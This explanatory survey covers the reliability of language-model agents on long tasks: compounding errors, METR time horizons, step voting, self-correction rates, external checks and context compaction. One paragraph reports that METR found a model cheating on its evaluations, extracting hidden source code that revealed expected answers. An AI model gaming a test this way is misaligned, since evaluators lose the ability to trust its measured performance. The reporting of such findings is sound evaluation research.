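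Mistakes that cluster in this way are not independent, and clustering can make flawless runs more common at a given average accuracy. If a model gets 99% of steps right and makes its mistakes independently, about half of its 69-step runs are flawless. If a model instead gets every step wrong in 1% of its runs and every step right in the rest, it still gets 99% of steps right, but 99% of its runs are flawless, however long they are.

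Reasoning models largely avoided self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning, and asking them to verify their answers did not fully prevent it.

Reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the test software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, so part of the benefit probably comes from not relying on the faulty text.

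Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. When the models had to add up a whole list of words at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. These were the longest lists that leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time, with the error rate that p<sup>n</sup> would imply:

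| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The numbers in a list can be added in any order, so the models might do worse on a task where each step depends on the result of the previous step.

### Mistakes that an agent can undo

The p<sup>n</sup> argument also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Bachmann and colleagues found many chains in which the model reached the right answer even after its chance of success had dropped sharply. If a model repairs a share c of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − c). A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes would have a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired none.

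Agents do reverse wrong decisions, but some mistakes take a long time to show. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,809 recorded runs in software engineering and AI research for points where an agent had two possible directions and one turned out better. In some runs, the agent took the worse direction, saw it fail and switched to one that worked, but in others it never noticed the mistake.

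Pan's team turned 502 of these points into questions. They showed 14 models only the work up to each point and asked which of two directions was better. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the work so far contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0% when the evidence came from substantial later work.

More reasoning made almost no difference. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% overall, and its accuracy was 0.2 points lower at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest. This makes sense if the evidence needed to choose correctly doesn't exist yet. An agent can fix a wrong choice only after a test or some other result exposes it, and by then it may have built a lot of work on that choice.

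### Voting on a million small steps

Another approach is to catch each mistake before later steps build on it, by doing every step several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate quickly fell to zero with more.

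Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made separate calls to it for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the resulting position, and the software put these into the prompt for the next move, so the model never had to read the long history of the game.

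For each move, the software collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

Suppose the model makes a mistake on one move in 1,000, which is roughly what the researchers measured. Without voting, its chance of getting every move right would be about 10<sup>−456</sup>. If an answer needs a lead of two votes, a wrong one wins about once in a million moves, and the whole run succeeds 35% of the time. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time.

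The researchers required a lead of three votes, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million model calls. At this error rate, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 1,000 times as long, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to decide. Mistakes were more common in overly long or badly formatted answers, so the software discarded any answer that broke the format or reached 750 tokens. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

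Voting on larger pieces of the task would not have worked. If each answer had covered 10,000 moves, only about 1 in 22,000 would have been entirely right, so the software would have had to collect thousands of answers to find a correct one.

A task suits this method if someone knows how to divide it into steps, the model usually gets each step right, and a short text can hold everything needed for the next step. A program must also be able to check whether two answers agree. Composing a long list of permutations meets these conditions. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy for the puzzle, so their experiment tested only whether the models could carry it out. In preliminary experiments, models also split up multiplications of large numbers without being given a strategy, with promising results.

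Much professional work is harder to split. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody could list the steps at the start, and a short note might leave out something that matters later.

### Current time horizons

METR's time horizons measure how well agents do on longer tasks when they can write freely, run code and change course. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task.

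The estimates have risen quickly but become much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contains few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

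Cheating made the next measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

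METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

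An agent with a long 50% horizon can have a much shorter 80% horizon. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 13 hours. If the ratio between its two horizons were the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be less than four hours. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

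A 40-hour working week is also 60 to 160 times as long as the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for Astra without written reasoning. But this ratio is only a rough guide to what writing adds, because the two tests use different tasks and METR's agents also learn from running code.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and most have results that a program can score. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew it. The November test also included work that requires more judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

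Figures from inside AI companies point to a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with those that OpenAI and Google found for their own research work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from messier work.

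## When self-critique improves an answer

A model that repairs most of its mistakes can complete much longer chains than one that repairs none. Developers can try to increase the share it repairs with a self-critique loop, which has four steps:

1. Draft: the model answers the question.
2. Critique: software puts the question and the draft into a new prompt and asks the model to look for faults.
3. Revise: the model reads the question, the draft and the critique, and writes a new answer.
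4. Stop: the loop ends after a set number of rounds, when the critique finds no fault, or when the answer passes an outside test.

Self-critique can improve an answer because the critique comes after the whole draft and can draw on all of it, while the attention mask keeps the early part of a draft from drawing on the later part. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. However, the model may also change answers that were right.

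### Repairs and breaks

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, e the chance that a revision breaks a correct answer, and f the chance that it repairs a wrong one. After one round, the share of correct answers is

a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and then reviews its answers. If it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10% of its wrong answers, it keeps 57 right answers and gains 4, so accuracy rises to 61%. If it instead spoils 10% and corrects 5%, it keeps 54 and gains 2, and accuracy falls to 56%.

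Over many rounds, accuracy settles at f/(e + f), where each round breaks as many correct answers as it fixes wrong ones. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − e − f, which is 0.85 in both cases.

| Rounds of revision | e = 0.05, f = 0.10 | e = 0.10, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 61% | 56% |
| 5 | 64% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |
| Limit | 67% | 33% |

If each round of revision fixes a fraction f of a model's wrong answers and breaks a fraction e of its right ones, accuracy approaches f/(e + f) regardless of where it starts. A model that starts above that limit therefore gets worse. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if f is more than nine times e.

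Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. In each round, they simply showed the model its last answer and asked the question again. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close, and accuracy approached the same final level even when they changed the starting accuracy.

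A high repair rate does not prove that a model can find its mistakes. If it gets a question right 60% of the time, answering again from scratch repairs 60% of its wrong answers and breaks 40% of its right ones, and accuracy stays at 60%. To show that the model learned something from its draft, researchers have to compare its revised answers with fresh ones.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and early doubts

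*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) describes two methods from 2023 that made such loops popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision over several passes, with no outside information. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, starts from an outside signal, such as a reward. The model writes a note on what the signal implies, and the software stores it for the model to read on its next attempt. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Reflexion worked well on tasks with clear outside signals, such as writing code.

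Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Critics also found that some reported gains from self-correction depended on the answer key. If software uses the key to select only wrong drafts for revision, the model can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so e is zero by design.

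### Tasks on which checking is easy

More recent models can sometimes correct themselves without help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks and gave them no outside feedback. They report repairs and breaks as shares of all the questions. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right first answers gives f and e:

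| Model and test | Right at first | e | f | Right after revision | f/(e + f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 8% | 11% | 42.8% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% | 14% |

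SAT is the general form of the 3SAT puzzle. Finding true-or-false values that meet every condition is hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and they corrected at least half of their wrong answers.

BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the table shows its multiple-choice part. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but its accuracy hardly changed because it was already close to the level at which corrections and new errors cancel out. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge, the model's second answer was right 23% of the time when its first had been right and 12% when its first had been wrong, so most of its few right answers were probably close to guesses.

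Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it is to check an answer on each BBEH task. Revision helped more on the tasks these models rated as easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In the word game Codenames, where a clue isn't simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

The experiment did not compare revised answers with fresh ones. But answering again from scratch should leave average accuracy about the same, so it can't explain Mistral Large's 30-point gain on SAT. Revision also gives a model more tokens to work with, so a longer first attempt might have helped as much.

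### Errors that a model overlooks in its own answer

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, Tsui inserted "The answer is 3" into the model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?", and the model stopped there. When the user's message contained the same statement, the model corrected it.

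Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

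This number does not measure how often models overlook mistakes they actually make, because most of the inserted errors were ones the model had not made, and some were so simple that it probably never would. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

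Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its own replies, but from 87% when "Wait" followed. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow right answers. Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often the word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

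Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the datasets commonly used to train models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

### Revising compared with answering again

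In July 2026, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revision by models and by people. Five models and a group of paid online workers answered each question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. These are the results when they revised their own answers on two of the tests:

| | Math explanations, first | Math explanations, revised | Order of events, first | Order of events, revised |
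|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 38.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 52.0% |

The task in the math test was to choose which of four explanations fits a given answer. In a third test, it was to give the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. People's ratings improved with revision, while all five models' ratings got worse.

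Tao and colleagues also had each model answer every question again without seeing its first answer, and repeated the experiment ten times. On the math and event-order tests, revised answers were about as accurate as fresh ones, with no significant difference in eight of ten comparisons. The other two involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse with revision on the math test (80.9% against 82.9%) and better on the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%). The paper's text omits this gain and states that revision never significantly beat a fresh answer. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost a little accuracy when they revised their math answers.

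The models could partly tell which of their answers were wrong. On the math test, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. When the researchers told them only whether each answer was right or wrong, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers but repaired only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. Guessing among the other three options would repair 33%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 clearly did better than that.

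Rereading an answer can improve it even without outside information, because a question can determine its answer without the model having done the work to find it, and a second pass can do some of that work. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information. But the same argument would rule out gains from written reasoning, which also adds no outside information, yet doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems.

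The experiment left little room for such work because the prompt asked for only an answer and a one- or two-sentence comment. It also presented the draft as another person's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead asked the models to change film ratings only where they found a specific error, the models revised much less and did less harm, though still some. The limit on comments can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers and still did not improve its answers about the order of events.

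### When the feedback is correct

A one-word verdict gives a model little information for correcting its answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested much better feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and, where available, the full solution to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The model being tested had up to ten attempts and could read all its earlier answers and feedback.

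Detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AIME 2024 problems to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed after two to four rounds. Even the best models ended below the level they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback, by 15% to 25% on AIME and by 3% to 8% on the science questions in GPQA.

The software retried only wrong answers, so e was zero. With a constant repair rate of 30% per round, fewer than 3% of the errors would have remained after ten rounds. The plateau therefore suggests that the rate varies between questions. If half of a model's wrong answers have a 20% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none, f starts at 10% and falls as the model fixes the repairable answers. A model that starts at 60% accuracy would then level off at 80%, though the simple formula gives 100%.

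On multiple-choice questions, a model could reach the right answer by trying each option in turn, but the models often returned to one or two options that had already been shown to be wrong. Telling them to avoid earlier answers, or making their choices more random, improved the results but did not fully solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found no clear cause. The models' confidence didn't explain which errors persisted, and different models kept failing on different questions.

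Models may also write poor feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan showed eight small models their wrong answers along with the right ones, and asked them to write hints for a new attempt. The hints raised overall accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, and gains tended to be smaller when the hints were longer. Many of the hints were vague, illogical or repetitive.

Zhou tried to improve critiques by requiring an 8-billion-parameter model to choose one of five error types and state a rule for correcting it. In 96 of 100 first critiques, the model identified the format of the answer as the problem. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for free-form critiques. With only 100 questions, this difference could be due to chance, but the critiques were clearly of little use.

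### Training a model to correct itself

Training can change both rates. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning written by other models, many of which included corrections, and this reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples weren't about math, but the model got better at correcting errors in math problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

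Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer already teaches some of this habit. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, rewarded useful revisions directly. Their model could revise its reasoning at any point while writing it, and marked each revision. Its final answer earned a reward of 1 if it was clearly better than the average quality of several answers the model had written without revising, −1 if it was clearly worse, and −0.5 if it was about the same, to discourage needless revision. The model also earned rewards for accuracy and correct formatting.

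Across ten tests, this training raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.2 points and cut the number of tokens it wrote by 41.6%. The older Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 55.9 to 61.7, but about four fifths of that gain came from two tests, one of general knowledge and one of summarization. Its score on the GSM8K word problems did not change. The training may therefore have improved things besides error correction, such as how the model presents its answers.

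In the same comparison, SCoRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to teach self-correction, raised the average score for Qwen3-8B from 60.9 to 64.0 but lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B to 48.2. An untrained Qwen3-8B scored 72.8, higher than any of these trained models, when it could consult the right answers to decide which of its own to change.

### What an external check adds

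An external check is a signal from outside the model about whether a draft is right. When the draft is a program, the check can be a set of unit tests, each of which runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the draft fails, the model can read the error message and try again. If it passes, the software running the model keeps the draft and stops.

With a reliable check, the software never replaces a right draft, so e falls to almost zero. After t rounds, accuracy is

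1 − (1 − a)(1 − f)<sup>t</sup>.

In the earlier example with a = 0.60 and f = 0.10, accuracy now reaches 86% after ten rounds and 95% after twenty, instead of leveling off at 67%. The model is no better at repairing answers than before, but it only needs enough attempts, as long as every question has some chance of success.

Few checks are perfect. A sorting program may pass every test and still fail on a list with repeated entries, because no test included one. Suppose that each new draft is right with probability f, and that the check accepts every right draft but also a share v of the wrong ones. The first draft it accepts is then right with probability

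f / (f + (1 − f)v).

Suppose a check accepts every right draft and 1% of wrong ones. If one draft in ten is right, 92% of accepted drafts are right. The share falls to 50% if one draft in 100 is right, and to 9% if one in 1,000 is. On hard problems, more attempts mainly create more chances for a wrong draft to pass, so a long search needs a very strict check.

Proofs written in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests, so developers often use a model as the verifier. In July 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published a pipeline that did this for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof, and the same model, given a different prompt, searched it for errors and gaps. Gemini then revised the proof, and the software accepted it only after it had passed the review several times. The pipeline solved five of the six problems.

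This verifier shares the solver's weaknesses, so it is only partly an external check. If each review independently had a 10% chance of missing a bad proof, all five reviews would miss only one bad proof in 100,000. But if the verifier always overlooks a certain kind of gap, more reviews won't catch it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Proof checkers are much stricter. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve, but v for the proof itself is practically zero.

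In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found the proof, using a model that is not publicly available.

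OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and encouraged them to try different approaches. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

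The Lean check thus came after the search. OpenAI doesn't mention the agents using a proof checker during the search, though they may have, since they could run code. If they didn't, they had to judge a long argument mostly by rereading it and testing parts of it, and they judged it well enough for the result to pass the Lean check. OpenAI also doesn't report how many arguments the agents accepted and later found to be wrong, which we would need to estimate e or f.

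The agents reused text in at least three ways:

- Agents in the same group sent each other messages, 2.7 million in all for this problem.
- OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt.
- A group of nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem, about the same equations without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

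The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. If 10,000 agents had shared the work equally, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, most of what an agent wrote never reached another agent directly. Codex's summaries could therefore have had a large influence on the search, but OpenAI did not explain in its account how Codex chose what to pass on, or whether anything checked those insights before other agents built on them.

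## Memory files and summaries beyond the context window

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote an average of 13 million tokens each. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the context windows of current agents at roughly 200,000 to one million tokens, so an agent that writes that much cannot keep all of its work in context. It can continue from a summary that replaces the old text (compaction) or from notes in a memory file.

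### Why running longer is not enough

A window of 128,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 200,000, can contain a finite number of different texts, about 10<sup>678,532</sup>. If the system stores nothing outside the window and always picks the most likely token, each state of the window determines the next. The system must therefore eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same loop forever.

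The limit also means that such a system can't always tell whether two long files are identical if it reads them piece by piece, one after the other. The window holds at most about 2.25 million bits, but a 300-kilobyte file has 2.4 million, so there are more possible files than states of the window. At least two different files must therefore leave the window in the same state. If the second file matches one of these, the system gives the same answer whichever of the two it read first, and one of those answers is wrong.

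Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, prove that compaction alone does not remove this limit, because the summary goes back into the same window. The proofs that transformers are Turing complete do not help here, because most of them let the window or the numerical precision grow. For a fixed model, the result depends on what the surrounding software stores:

| What the software keeps | What the whole system can compute |
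|---|---|
| A summary in place of the old text | Only what a machine with constant memory can |
| A queue of text that cannot grow | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| A queue of text that can grow | Anything a computer can |
| Memory that the model can read and write | Anything a computer can |

With a queue, the model reads the tokens at the front, then the software removes the first one and adds the model's output at the back. The queue stays the same length if the model adds one token per step, but it can grow without limit if the model may add two. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses this idea to argue that a model can carry out any computation without separate memory.

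Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a model with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with an unlimited context window and no matter what intermediate text it writes. On long enough inputs, the numbers that encode positions start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. An agent built from the same kind of network can do this arithmetic if it carries out one small step at a time and keeps the results in an external memory.

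### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model could act as the processor of a general-purpose computer without further training. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the memory was a dictionary that stores a value under each name. The software repeated a short cycle:

1. Fetch the prompt stored under the name "op".
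2. Insert any values from memory that the prompt refers to.
3. Run the model on the prompt.
4. Find the assignments in the model's output and carry them out. One of them puts the next prompt under "op".

The cycle ends when "op" contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans wrote 15 prompts, one for each state of a small universal Turing machine, which can simulate every other Turing machine. Its tape holds only zeros and ones. If the machine is in state A and reads a 0, for example, the model outputs instructions for the software to write 0, move one cell to the right and load the prompt for state B. The 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 inputs. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29, and every output was correct. The model was set to always pick the most likely token, so a given prompt always produces the same output,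 and the 29 checks therefore cover computations of any length.

The construction assumes unlimited memory and software that can find assignments in text and track the tape position with a counter of any size. Schuurmans restricted the software to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that it could not do the whole computation alone. The 2024 paper still counts this software as a weakness of the result. Cui and colleagues point out that if the software can run arbitrary programs, the system can compute anything, whatever the model does.

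The model only had to work as a table with 29 entries and did not select what to store. Schuurmans calls its behavior brittle even in this role, and could not get it to handle "if–then–else" instructions reliably. The result shows that the fixed window is no barrier in principle, but not that a model can manage its own memory well.

Qiao and colleagues tested a similar loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Three models solved the expressions either in a single response with written reasoning or in the loop, where the model chose the next operation, the software extracted it, the model computed it, and the software put the result back into the stored expression. At 30 operations, the loop was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, but on short expressions it sometimes did worse. With the loop, GLM-4.5-Air's mathematical mistakes caused 126 failures, down from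 341, but cut-off or badly formatted output caused 90, up from 11. Part of the gain probably came from the software, which copied the rest of the expression without errors.

### Compaction step by step

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure for agents that write software:

1. Trigger. The software counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when the space left falls below a threshold. With a budget of 64,000 tokens and a threshold of 10,240, this happens after roughly 54,000 tokens.
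2. Summary. The software adds an instruction to the history, and the model writes a summary. The instruction asks for the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps.
3. Rebuilt context. The software starts a new window with the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word.
4. Continuation. The agent works on from there until the window fills up again. The next summary covers the previous summary and everything since.

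In this design, the user's request carries over to the next context window only if the summary restates it. Other systems copy the request word for word into each new window.

Developers often trigger compaction long before the window is full, because models become less accurate as the text grows, even when it contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. In the paper's tests, the agent spent 26% to 44% of the running time waiting for the model to write summaries.

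### What goes into a memory file

A file does not have to fit in the window, and its contents stay exact until something edits them. But the model can use a file only after the software or the model itself loads it. Developers therefore have to settle what the system saves, when it reads the text again and who may change it. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built a system for everyday requests, such as researching a topic and preparing a report, that makes these choices as follows:

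- Saving: the software divides the request into at most six subtasks. At the end of each one, the model submits a short answer and a list of the files it has produced. The detailed record of its steps goes no further.
- Reading: the next subtask starts with the earlier answers and the names of the files, which the model can open when it needs them.
- Editing: the model can create and change files during any subtask, so it can also spoil earlier work. The software keeps the original request, and a final check compares the finished product with it.

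The system also compacts the text within a subtask when it reaches 90% of the budget. On 104 tasks, it ran for an average of 54 minutes and scored 0.821 out of 1. Without the division into subtasks and the final check, it scored 0.771 and took 28 minutes. Zheng and colleagues left the memory on in every version, because without it the agent overflowed its window or lost its progress and could not finish. The experiment therefore does not measure how much a better memory would help.

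From September 20 to 23, 2026, Xia and colleagues ran two agents that traded on live markets with simulated money. One of them produced 5,336 responses and compacted its history into a summary 56 times. If each summary had a 98% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail would survive all 56 only about a third of the time. A detail saved in a file would still be there, but the agent would need a cue to look for it.

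### One task across three windows

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove all calls to an outdated function from a.py, keep the calls in b.py, and make sure the tests pass. The software copies this request into every new context window.

In the first window, the agent reads both files and finds that b.py needs the function to open old data. It tries one fix, which breaks a test, so it undoes the change and starts on a different one. By the time the window fills up, the agent has edited half of a.py. The summary lists the remaining calls, the reason to leave b.py alone, and the fix that failed.

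In the second window, the agent finishes a.py and writes three lines in a progress file: a.py is finished, b.py must keep the function because old data depends on it, and the next step is to run all the tests. The second summary is shorter than the first and mentions neither b.py nor the failed fix.

In the third window, the agent reads the progress file and runs the tests. One test fails, and the obvious fix is the one that already failed in the first window. The agent's context contains no record of that attempt, so it may well try the same fix again.

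| | At the start of window 2 | At the start of window 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Word for word | Word for word |
| Edits to a.py | On disk | On disk |
| Why b.py needs the function | In the summary | In the progress file |
| The fix that failed | In the summary | Lost |
| Test output from window 1 | Lost, but the agent can rerun the tests | Lost |

The example adapts a real run that Chen, Pan and colleagues recorded, but the real run ended worse. The agent had finished a.py and only needed to test it, but the summary described the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent then deleted the function from b.py as well, and the tests failed.

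### How much depends on the summary

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the summary by changing only the model that wrote it. The agent was always GLM-4.7-Flash, working on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. It solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The best and worst results differ by 13 tasks, although the agent needed only about one summary per run.

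Compaction doesn't always beat stopping when the window is full. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 50.5% on the software tasks but lowered it from 14.6% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on both the work and the summaries, with the same reward for finishing the task. Its scores rose to 56.0% on the software tasks and 20.2% on Terminal-Bench. The larger GLM-4.5-Air rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on the software tasks. It reached 64.5% when trained only on the work, and 64.0% when trained with a window twice as long instead of compaction. With training, the summaries grew longer and more detailed, and the agent needed fewer of them.

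In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 leading models as summarizers on 200 tasks: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. They kept only tasks that the working agent had solved in all three runs. They interrupted one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had each model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the shortened history, with no more steps than the successful run had left.

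On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, with 68.5%, and the weakest model reached 46.0%. The results also depended on when the handover took place:

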